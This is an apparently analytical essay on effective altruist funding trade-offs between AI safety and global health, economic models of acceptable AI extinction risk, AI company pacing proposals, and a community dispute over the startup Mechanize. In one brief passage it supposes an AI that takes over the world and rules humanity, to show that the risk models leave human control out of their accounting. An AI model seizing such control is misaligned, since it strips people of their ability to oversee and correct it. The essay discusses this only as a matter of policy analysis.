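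In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the organization, explained the reason with an example about hens. He estimated that campaigns against cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent, while malaria nets bought a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. Very few weights would make the two causes roughly equal, so the choice of weight more or less determines which cause looks better.

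Averaging over the possible weights doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the unit, as Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, pointed out in a 2018 post. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hen counts for 1% of a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. In units of people, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 hens is better than helping 1,000 people. In units of hens, a person is worth either 100 hens or an astronomical number of them. The average is then astronomical, so helping the people is better, even though the beliefs are the same.

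Valuing the distant future causes a similar problem. The 2018 post gave a better than 10% chance that its author would eventually conclude that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. In a single calculation, a 10% chance of a trillionfold increase multiplies the value of the work by 100 billion, and malaria nets would get nothing. Open Philanthropy objected that this begs the question against people who favor nets because they distrust speculation about the far future, since the calculation relies on such speculation. It chose separate budgets partly to keep estimates like this from determining how all its money is spent.

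Diminishing returns are a more practical argument for spreading money across worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in a field like AI safety, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, and one worldview offers opportunities five times as good as those of each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10. But spreading does more good only if the best worldview's opportunities are less than nine times as good as the others'. Anyone who believes the figures Bostrom used for the future would therefore spend all the money on preventing extinction.

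The donors also appeal to fairness. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares the arrangement to an advance agreement among friends to share any lottery winnings. People with different values who didn't know which of them would become rich might make a similar deal. Under Karnofsky's assumption, the winner would give up half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and everyone else would gain a lot.

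Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on a philosophical claim, which it admits is controversial, that worldviews are often "incommensurable" because they have no common scale. It therefore allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will not do the most good by any single standard. Fiske and Tetlock used the same word to describe cases like a parent who thinks it is wrong to put a price on a child, whereas Coefficient Giving thinks nobody has found the right exchange rate between worldviews. Its staff don't treat people who propose a rate as disloyal, and they say they might choose differently if they came to think one worldview was overwhelmingly better.

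### Comparing grants within global health

Within its health and wellbeing budget, Coefficient Giving compares very different grants on one scale. It lowered its funding bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. For a health program, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 under the old bar.

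GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in different units, so Coefficient Giving must convert them before deciding how much to send. Coefficient Giving revised the conversion in December 2025, after researchers at both organizations had assessed a sample of each other's grants. The two organizations nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, many of them riskier bets on policy or research, about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. In 2022 the ratio for its own grants was only 1.27. The researchers and the grants were different each time, so it is hard to tell what caused the change.

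Coefficient Giving gave both sets of researchers equal weight, which raised its adjustment in GiveWell's favor by about 36%, from 1.18 to 1.6. It had also learned that health accounted for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not the 50% it had assumed. Because it values health 25% more highly relative to income than GiveWell does, the larger health share added another 6%. Together the changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% more cost-effective.

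That revision may have affected where hundreds of millions of dollars went. Under the new conversion, GiveWell's bar of 6 times its benchmark equals about 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's units, so the weakest grants GiveWell makes look a third better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would make itself. Under the old conversion, they would have scored about 930x, just below Coefficient Giving's bar. Coefficient Giving says it chose GiveWell for the extra money mainly to bring the two bars closer together. It also warns readers not to take the estimates literally.

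The funder compared its own work with that of an outside group, GiveWell, found that it might have been too generous to itself, and published the numbers. It aims to give GiveWell slightly more than the calculation implies because it suspects it is still somewhat biased toward its own projects. It makes no similar comparison between its health and AI budgets.

### How AI grants get approved

Open Philanthropy also sets a bar for its catastrophe budget, but this one works more like a ranking. In November 2022, it paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided how selective to be. Its staff sorted past grants into tiers. About 40% of the grants from the previous 18 months, by value, would have qualified under the stricter rules that followed. Another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. So the funder has been willing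 to tell people who work on existential risk that their projects no longer meet its standards.

Coefficient Giving has since become much faster at approving grants. A typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

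GiveWell's $276 million grant for nets in the DRC came with a public model, a range of uncertainty and a check against survey data, so readers can dispute specific assumptions, such as how many children sleep under each net. The September post about AI contains no estimate of how much any grant should reduce the risk of catastrophe. The money for Resolution would prevent about 14,500 deaths at GiveWell's funding threshold of about $11,000 per death prevented. A supporter could reasonably think the research is worth more than that, but would have to trust the funder's judgment.

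Coefficient Giving has good reasons to move quickly. It thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and new organizations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now may achieve more than the same grant in two years. Staff time is also the main limit on its AI work, and a six-month investigation of one project could keep staff from finding three others. Twelve days may also be enough to judge a well-known mathematician's plan for a first grant.

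Speed doesn't explain the lack of numbers, though, and neither does uncertainty alone. In global health, Coefficient Giving estimates the value of risky policy grants by guessing how likely they are to succeed and how long their effects will last. It could make similar guesses about AI. Nobody could check them against results, but it could still publish rough ranges and explain which assumptions matter most.

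### What separate budgets protect

Coefficient Giving keeps separate budgets for different causes, which would be a strange choice if its leaders held existential risk sacred. They took seriously an argument for spending everything on preventing extinction, but deliberately didn't let it decide the whole budget. In 2018 they expected to give at least 50% of their money to long-term causes and about 10% to "straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations. In 2025, AI safety and biosecurity received $416 million, about two-fifths of the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder's largest grant ever, made in August 2026, is paying for mosquito nets in the DRC.

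Karnofsky even criticized the kind of reasoning that would make the cause untouchable. He described people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the stakes are so high if the arguments are right. To him, they seemed to leave themselves no realistic possibility of changing their minds.

But separate budgets also mean that an AI grant competes only with other work on catastrophes, not with bed nets. If someone proved that half the AI portfolio was useless, the obvious response would be to find better AI projects, and the money might never leave the budget. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews. In 2018 it planned to collect staff views on the key questions but said the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. An outsider can't tell what evidence would lead Moskovitz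 and Tuna to reduce AI's share.

The separation protects funding for hens and malaria nets as much as funding for AI, and evidence can still affect the division in some ways. Open Philanthropy wanted more money to go to worldviews with unusually good opportunities by their own standards, and a worldview can lose credibility. Berger spent most of his career there on global health and policy, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) records that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind after several years in which he expected progress to slow and it didn't. That shows only that he responds to evidence for more AI funding.

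AI grants could be compared directly with health grants. Suppose an AI grant had to meet the health budget's bar of $100 per year of healthy life, counting only people alive today. If extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each of 8.2 billion people, as Lewis assumed, $1 billion would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. Many people who work on AI safety would expect a larger reduction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2018 that benefits to people living now might justify some work on catastrophes. If it had published such an estimate for its AI portfolio, critics could at least argue about whether a reduction of 0.004 percentage points was realistic.

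Berger has defended this arrangement for years. In one interview he said that many causes have an internal logic that is compelling but somewhat totalizing, and that a funder might not be ready to follow any of them all the way. He also seems to value balance for its own sake more than some colleagues do. He sees GiveWell's safer, well-tested grants as a modest way to diversify from the funder's riskier ones. Otis Reid, who leads the funder's health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of bars already accounts for the benefit of diversifying.

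In the March letter, Berger wrote that the organization tries to equalize the returns on its last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". He acknowledged that giving more to one worldview can still mean less for another. But because nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, he wanted staff to think less about such trade-offs and more about ambitious goals. A grantmaker who helps start an excellent organization may well do more good than one who spends the same time choosing between two average grants. But rising budgets make opportunity costs easier to ignore. The organization's habit of comparing causes will face a harder test when there isn't enough money for both AI and global health.

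### Objections to the GiveWell commitment

Some effective altruists thought the $1 billion was a mistake. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one member argued that over ten years, donations to AI safety, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming technology would do much more good. Others replied that the funder had much more to give, and that Moskovitz had said budgets were rising sharply in every category. The critic, who had assumed the money was coming out of the other causes, then became much less opposed.

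The critic complained about expected returns and showed no sign of outrage at the people who had chosen malaria. The reply settled less than it seemed to, because even when every budget grows, a dollar spent on nets can't also pay for AI research later. The critic's question was still a good one, but the discussion ended without anyone comparing the returns.

How soon Coefficient Giving spends its global health money depends mostly on what it expects other donors to do. If much more money for global health arrives in a few years, the cheapest ways to save lives will get funded then anyway, so it makes sense to fund them now and help charities grow in the meantime. AI is a secondary reason to spend soon, because if it goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. A belief in transformative AI therefore increases current spending on bed nets as well as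 on AI safety. The funder called the July increase a one-off surge, but four months later it promised $3.5 billion more. Reid attributes the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster.

Other people liked the grant but worried about how much now depends on so few funders. One critic, who helps run a fund for growing health charities, pointed out that GiveWell and its largest supporter would both be exposed to the same volatile assets. The head of a charity that GiveWell has supported feared that a single mistake in method could spread through the whole field. He also expected large international charities to absorb most of the money and hire staff away from small ones that try new ideas. Pressure to spend quickly might weaken monitoring, since an anemia program can take up to a year to produce measurable changes in people's blood. Both critics disclosed that they could benefit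 from the changes they proposed.

The critic who helps run the fund also disagreed with a GiveWell employee about how much money GiveWell could use. The employee noted that many people had expected GiveWell to reach its limit at $500 million to $600 million a year, and that it had expanded its plans once more money was available. The critic replied that GiveWell had received more than it granted in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The $373.4 million that Coefficient Giving had funded by the end of November gives the critic some support. However, GiveWell also makes grants with other donors' money, and Coefficient Giving had warned in December 2025 that GiveWell probably couldn't spend its whole allocation within the year.

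Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the field should depend less on any single funder, including Coefficient Giving. The organization is offering between $200,000 and more than $50 million each to people who want to start or expand specialized funds that other donors could also support. This may spread decisions more widely, but Coefficient Giving will still choose which funds it backs.

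Much of the expected money will come from the AI industry. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Coefficient Giving pays for research and policy work that could restrict such companies but also hopes their wealth will fund its causes.

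To avoid one version of this conflict, it will give the shares it receives from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that by default it has no financial interest in the companies it funds. Berger told Smith that his organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But the policy doesn't cover donations from people who became rich at AI companies, and a funder that hopes for those donations has a reason to avoid offending the donors.

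## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

A funder that splits its money between AI safety and malaria nets is choosing between two good causes. It's harder to say how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for benefits AI could bring, such as much higher incomes or cures for most diseases. Someone who held humanity's survival sacred could give half their donations to malaria nets and still refuse to say what risk is acceptable. Some economists and philosophers have given numerical answers to this question.

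### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined a society that can use AI for as long as it likes. In each year of use, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. When the society stops using AI, people keep their new wealth and the danger ends. Jones valued a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year.

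Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Continuing therefore makes sense until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start, and this ratio rises as people get richer because they value their lives more and an extra dollar less. How soon it reaches ten depends on how fast extra consumption loses value.

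| Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Best number of years to use AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In the first row, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, and they would accept a one in three chance that everyone dies. In the second row, wellbeing has a ceiling about a sixth above its present level, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven. Economists disagree about which row is closest to how people value money, and that disagreement matters more to this question than most disputes about AI do.

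In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarizes Jones's work and notes that the tolerable risk of extinction rises greatly if AI reduces ordinary mortality as well as raising incomes. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and did nothing else, a risk of just under 50% would still leave people with more years on average. In Tetlock's terms, accepting a risk of extinction for economic growth looks like a taboo trade-off, but accepting it for longer lives looks like a tragic one, because lives are at stake on both sides.

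In this kind of model, giving more weight to future generations can justify taking more risk. Suppose AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year forever. If each later year counts 1% less than the one before, the largest risk worth taking is 50% under the assumption in the first row and 3.5% under the assumption in the second. If each later year counts only 0.1% less, which gives distant generations far more weight, the first figure rises to 75% and the second falls to 0.5%. Under the first assumption, descendants go on benefiting from faster growth without limit. Under the second, they would have become rich anyway, so AI gives them little compared with what they would lose through extinction.

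That 2% matters because Jones's simplest version has no growth without AI. Houlden's (2024) post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth to the model and let people make AI safer during a pause. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

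### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's first paper treats the danger as fixed. In the second, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce it. At the $10 million per life that American policymakers use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

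The 5% figure applies only if the money removes the whole risk. Removing only a fifth of the risk would be worth $1,000 per person a year, or about 1% of GDP. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion a year, more than 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on technical AI safety and related work in 2026. These sums are the most people should be willing to pay. If the first $50 billion did nearly all the good, spending the rest would be a waste.

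Jones's full model includes diminishing returns of this kind, and in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations. In one example, the best level of spending is about four times the US defense budget. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about their children and grandchildren.

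Counting everyone who might ever live would make the figure much higher. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason for governments not to rely on the argument from future generations, because that argument implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, which democratic governments can't ask of them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do, and it also limits how much they should spend.

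### Bostrom on deaths during a delay

Bostrom is best known in this debate for arguing that the astronomical value of the future justifies very long delays. In the 2026 paper, he sets future generations aside and considers when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom thinks their choice is closer to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk surgery. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

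The simplest version assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

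The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as a year of life now. With the 3% annual discount that Bostrom uses in later versions, the limit drops to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. For example, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

Besides building advanced AI now or never, people can wait while researchers make it safer. A year's delay is worthwhile if the safety progress saves more life than ordinary deaths take that year. Suppose researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best policy is to wait until the risk falls to about 19% before going ahead. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for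 Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times with a 3% discount.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
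| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying AI the longest makes sense when safety research is slow but still makes enough progress to justify the wait. If the research moves very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it makes no progress, the delay only leads to more deaths.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. The best strategy in the more elaborate versions of his model is therefore often to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In some versions, it is even worth speeding up the early stage to reach this period sooner. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

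### What critics said about the timing paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more limited. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programs. But critics feared that people would remember the surgery comparison without the qualifications.

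Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the gamble is worse, since it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that 97% is the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. There may also be moral reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from allowing technology to advance.

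That reply addresses the 97% figure, but the later versions still permit very large risks. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best policy without discounting is to launch after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

The critics also objected that people want things besides their own years of life, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed, but said that the interests of existing people were one part of a fuller moral view, and that this part was worth studying separately. This approach seems reasonable, but it means that nobody should read the waiting times as advice.

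A more technical weakness is that the paper overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. About 170,000 people die each day, so the true number is about 62 million, less than a third of Bostrom's figure and 0.76% of the population. The true rate is lower because most people now alive are far from old age. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the true rate lengthens the best wait without discounting from eight months to most of a decade.

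Counting future generations lengthens the best delay again. Bostrom cites a simpler rule that Binder posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, which compares the risk from AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If only humanity's survival matters, individual deaths during the delay don't count, and the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. With the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years.

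The size of the future cancels out of this rule because extinction would destroy the same future whether AI or an engineered pandemic caused it. Someone who thinks 10<sup>52</sup> lives are at stake still has a reason to build superintelligence eventually, and can say how safe it would have to be. Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI, and people who want a delay of decades could therefore use the same kind of calculation and disagree about the inputs.

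### Amodei's waiting period as a trade-off

On November 30, 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals on how fast to proceed with AI. One proposal accepts a limited loss in exchange for safety, while the other sounds absolute. Neither is evidence of what effective altruists hold sacred, because the two executives don't speak for the movement and their companies make money by building AI.

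Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small. He calls for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for research on the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be made safe.

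Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Amodei doesn't say how much risk the waiting period would remove, but we can work out how much it would have to remove to justify the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

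About 170,000 people die each day, so about 21 million people, or 0.26% of those alive, would die during a 126-day delay. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, the delay would be worth it for people now living if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.26 percentage points. Under Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a reduction of about 0.035 points would be enough. People who think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might find either reduction easy to achieve, though four months of research could also achieve very little.

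Critics who fear extinction mostly thought Amodei was willing to slow AI development too little. In an earlier post, Häggström had compared Amodei's approach to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make the risks small.

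Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project favors far more delay than Dario Amodei does. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the United States should resume, as slowly as it could without losing, if China seemed determined to race regardless.

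### OpenAI's promise never to surrender control

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their own future. Taken literally, their statement implies that no cure or increase in wealth, however large, could make up for losing that control.

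That commitment is stronger than it may seem, because the models above measure wellbeing and length of life but not control. In Bostrom's simplest version, an AI that took over the world and kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years would count as a success. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan and quality of life would prefer the 40 years they already expect only if they thought a year under the AI's rule was less than one thirty-fifth as good as a year now. There are still good reasons to refuse. Once people have given up control, they cannot make the AI keep its promises, and their descendants would have to live with a decision they never made.

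The rest of the proposal is much more flexible. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

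It also doesn't say what chance of losing control would be too high. If any chance above zero counted as surrender, OpenAI would have to stop work on superintelligence now, since nobody can rule out losing control. So the company must be willing to accept some probability. Tetlock and colleagues noted that people who declare a value infinite often accept unstated tradeoffs like this.

### Why a firm limit needn't be sacred

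A person can conclude from a calculation that AI should never be launched. In Bostrom's table, never launching is the best choice when the risk is 50% and researchers can't reduce it. If they can remove 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting 29 years is best. Someone who reached "never" this way would sound as absolute as someone who refused to do the calculation, but a better safety method could change their answer.

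People can also have good reasons to follow a fixed rule instead of calculating each time. Police enforce a blood alcohol limit, even though some people over it drive well, because drivers are bad judges of their own condition and have a motive to think they are fine. An AI company about to release a product worth billions is in a similar position, so it would do better to set its risk limit before it knows how much money is at stake.

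Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose ten companies each have a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and all agree that nobody should launch a system with a risk above 5%. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own system is safe enough, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic company. A shared limit based on something outsiders can measure would help, and companies would find it easier to obey if they knew their rivals had to. OpenAI makes this argument for common rules, and says it lost ground to competitors because of its pause in September.

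A limit like this works only if people don't reopen it whenever it becomes inconvenient. A safety officer who refuses to discuss an exception on the night before a launch may be following a sensible policy, so the refusal is weak evidence of a sacred value. Stronger evidence would be the same officer refusing to discuss the limit at a scheduled review, or thinking less of a colleague for asking where the number came from. People who chose a limit for its effects should be able to explain what benefits it gives up and what evidence would lead them to change it.

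People can adopt a limit on AI for considered reasons and come to treat it as sacred over time. Bostrom worries that a pause meant to last a few years could become permanent, especially if a political campaign had stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. People would then keep defending the ban after the reasons for it no longer applied, and anyone who proposed lifting it would seem willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

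## How members react when the priority of AI risk is challenged

Matthew Barnett considers himself an effective altruist and wants AI to arrive sooner. He explained why in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a thread he had started on the Effective Altruism Forum four years earlier. He expected AI to speed up medical research and save many people now alive, and he openly weighed this against the risk of extinction. He thought he would refuse a cure for aging if it raised that risk by 40 percentage points, but in more realistic cases he thought going faster was plausibly much better.

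If effective altruists treated protection from AI as sacred, Barnett's post should have angered them. But it reached a score of 134, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of it, thanked Barnett for keeping such views in the discussion. A year later, though, Barnett helped found a company that put those views into practice, and another member called him a traitor.

### The Mechanize dispute

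Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and forecasts their effects. Open Philanthropy had given it about $9 million, according to a commenter in *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (Leong, 2019). In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize with Barnett and Ege Erdil, both former Epoch researchers. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the startup aimed at "the full automation of the economy" and put its potential market at the $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that this was the opposite of keeping the world safe and that he was a traitor.

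On May 31, Barnett wrote on the Forum that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" just for co-founding an AI startup. Others in the discussion identified her as Elmore. Barnett said he still accepted the movement's principles, such as using evidence and setting priorities by the scale of a problem. But he said slowing AI down seemed to have become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than those principles did, even though the case for it depended on uncertain assumptions. He compared the reaction to cult behavior, and later admitted that the comparison may have made the argument more heated.

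Michael Dickens offered another explanation. He thought the problem was that Barnett had taken money from people who wanted to study AI trends to make AI safer, and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up. If so, Barnett had betrayed his funders, and even someone who didn't consider AI safety sacred could object.

Barnett denied misusing any funds. He said that Mechanize had its own investors and didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him didn't mention slowing AI. He thought it absurd to expect employees to stay permanently loyal to the opinions of their employer's past donors. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that he had misused anything. Dickens later wrote that Besiroglu had behaved badly but that he wasn't sure Barnett had.

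Leong had already made a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on misused money. Leong argued that forecasting groups need to hire some people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because a staff of believers would be biased, and that colleagues need to share what they know with the doubters. If the doubters then leave to profit from faster AI, the groups will become more reluctant to hire such people. Leong conceded that no well-defined norm had forbidden this. A commenter named Jason compared it to a lawyer training at an environmental charity and then going straight to a timber company. Jason would consider that lawyer a traitor of sorts, but probably wouldn't say the same of Barnett.

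The distrust remained in February 2026, when Leong was surprised that nobody had funded a competitor to Epoch that people could trust with sensitive findings. Leong still relied on Epoch's work in many cases. An Epoch employee replied by naming seven organizations that already did similar research and said more would be welcome.

### Who defended Barnett

Neel Nanda thought Mechanize was probably quite harmful, but called Elmore's post "pretty unreasonable" and saw no betrayal of Epoch's funders. Nanda had no objection to Barnett calling himself an effective altruist, reasoning that the movement is about using evidence to do the most good and that reasonable people disagree about AI. Nanda's comment scored 124, and the post it answered scored 71. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Barnett had acted reasonably given his beliefs, and was annoyed that others had left Barnett to do most of the defending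 himself.

Some of Barnett's critics tried to keep the argument fair. Leong found his post unpersuasive but, when its score was −1, asked readers not to vote it below zero. Leong also suggested that the main reason for Mechanize not to wait was the chance to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt called this a straw man because Barnett had given other reasons, though Greenblatt himself doubted that the company was the best way to do good, even given its founders' views.

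Members usually help one another informally, and Nanda did think they could reasonably withhold that help from someone whose work they consider harmful. Another commenter asked what that would mean in practice and got no answer. Members could sensibly avoid helping Mechanize by declining to introduce Barnett to investors, but barring him from speaking at a conference about malaria would look more like punishment.

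Members also disagreed about whether Elmore represented anyone but herself. Marcus Abramovitch objected when Barnett called her prominent, since many effective altruists treat campaigners for a pause as fringe. Another member pointed out that she had organized effective altruists at Harvard, written one of the Forum's most influential posts and based her career on the movement's principles. Nanda replied that she was prominent in the sense of being well known, but didn't speak for the movement.

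Elmore's own comments support Nanda. In June 2025 she complained in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022) that effective altruism had a "serious courage problem" and that members were afraid to oppose AI companies. Shapira's *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers* lists Elmore's public disputes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz, Coefficient Giving and others. If she is right, most members are too relaxed about the value she defends. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people protecting a sacred value would also want to punish those who fail to punish offenders. Elmore's complaint fits that prediction, but it is better evidence about her than about the people she criticizes.

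### Sacred value, broken trust or expected harm

The first sign of a sacred value is refusing to consider trade-offs, but several members described ones they would accept. In a 2024 reply to Barnett, Eli Lifland favored delaying AI by a few years but thought a delay of hundreds of years was more likely to be bad, because other dangers would remain. Leong accepted that there might be a case for speeding up AI if it would otherwise arrive so late that biotechnology caused a catastrophe first.

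Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, gave a more provocative answer on X. He said he would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably die in the meantime. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. Some effective altruists objected that he was favoring his friends and family over everyone else. Others replied that few members claim to be that impartial, and one suspected that nobody would have objected to his love for his family if he had wanted to slow AI down. They argued more about his reasons than about his willingness to say how much risk reduction would justify a delay.

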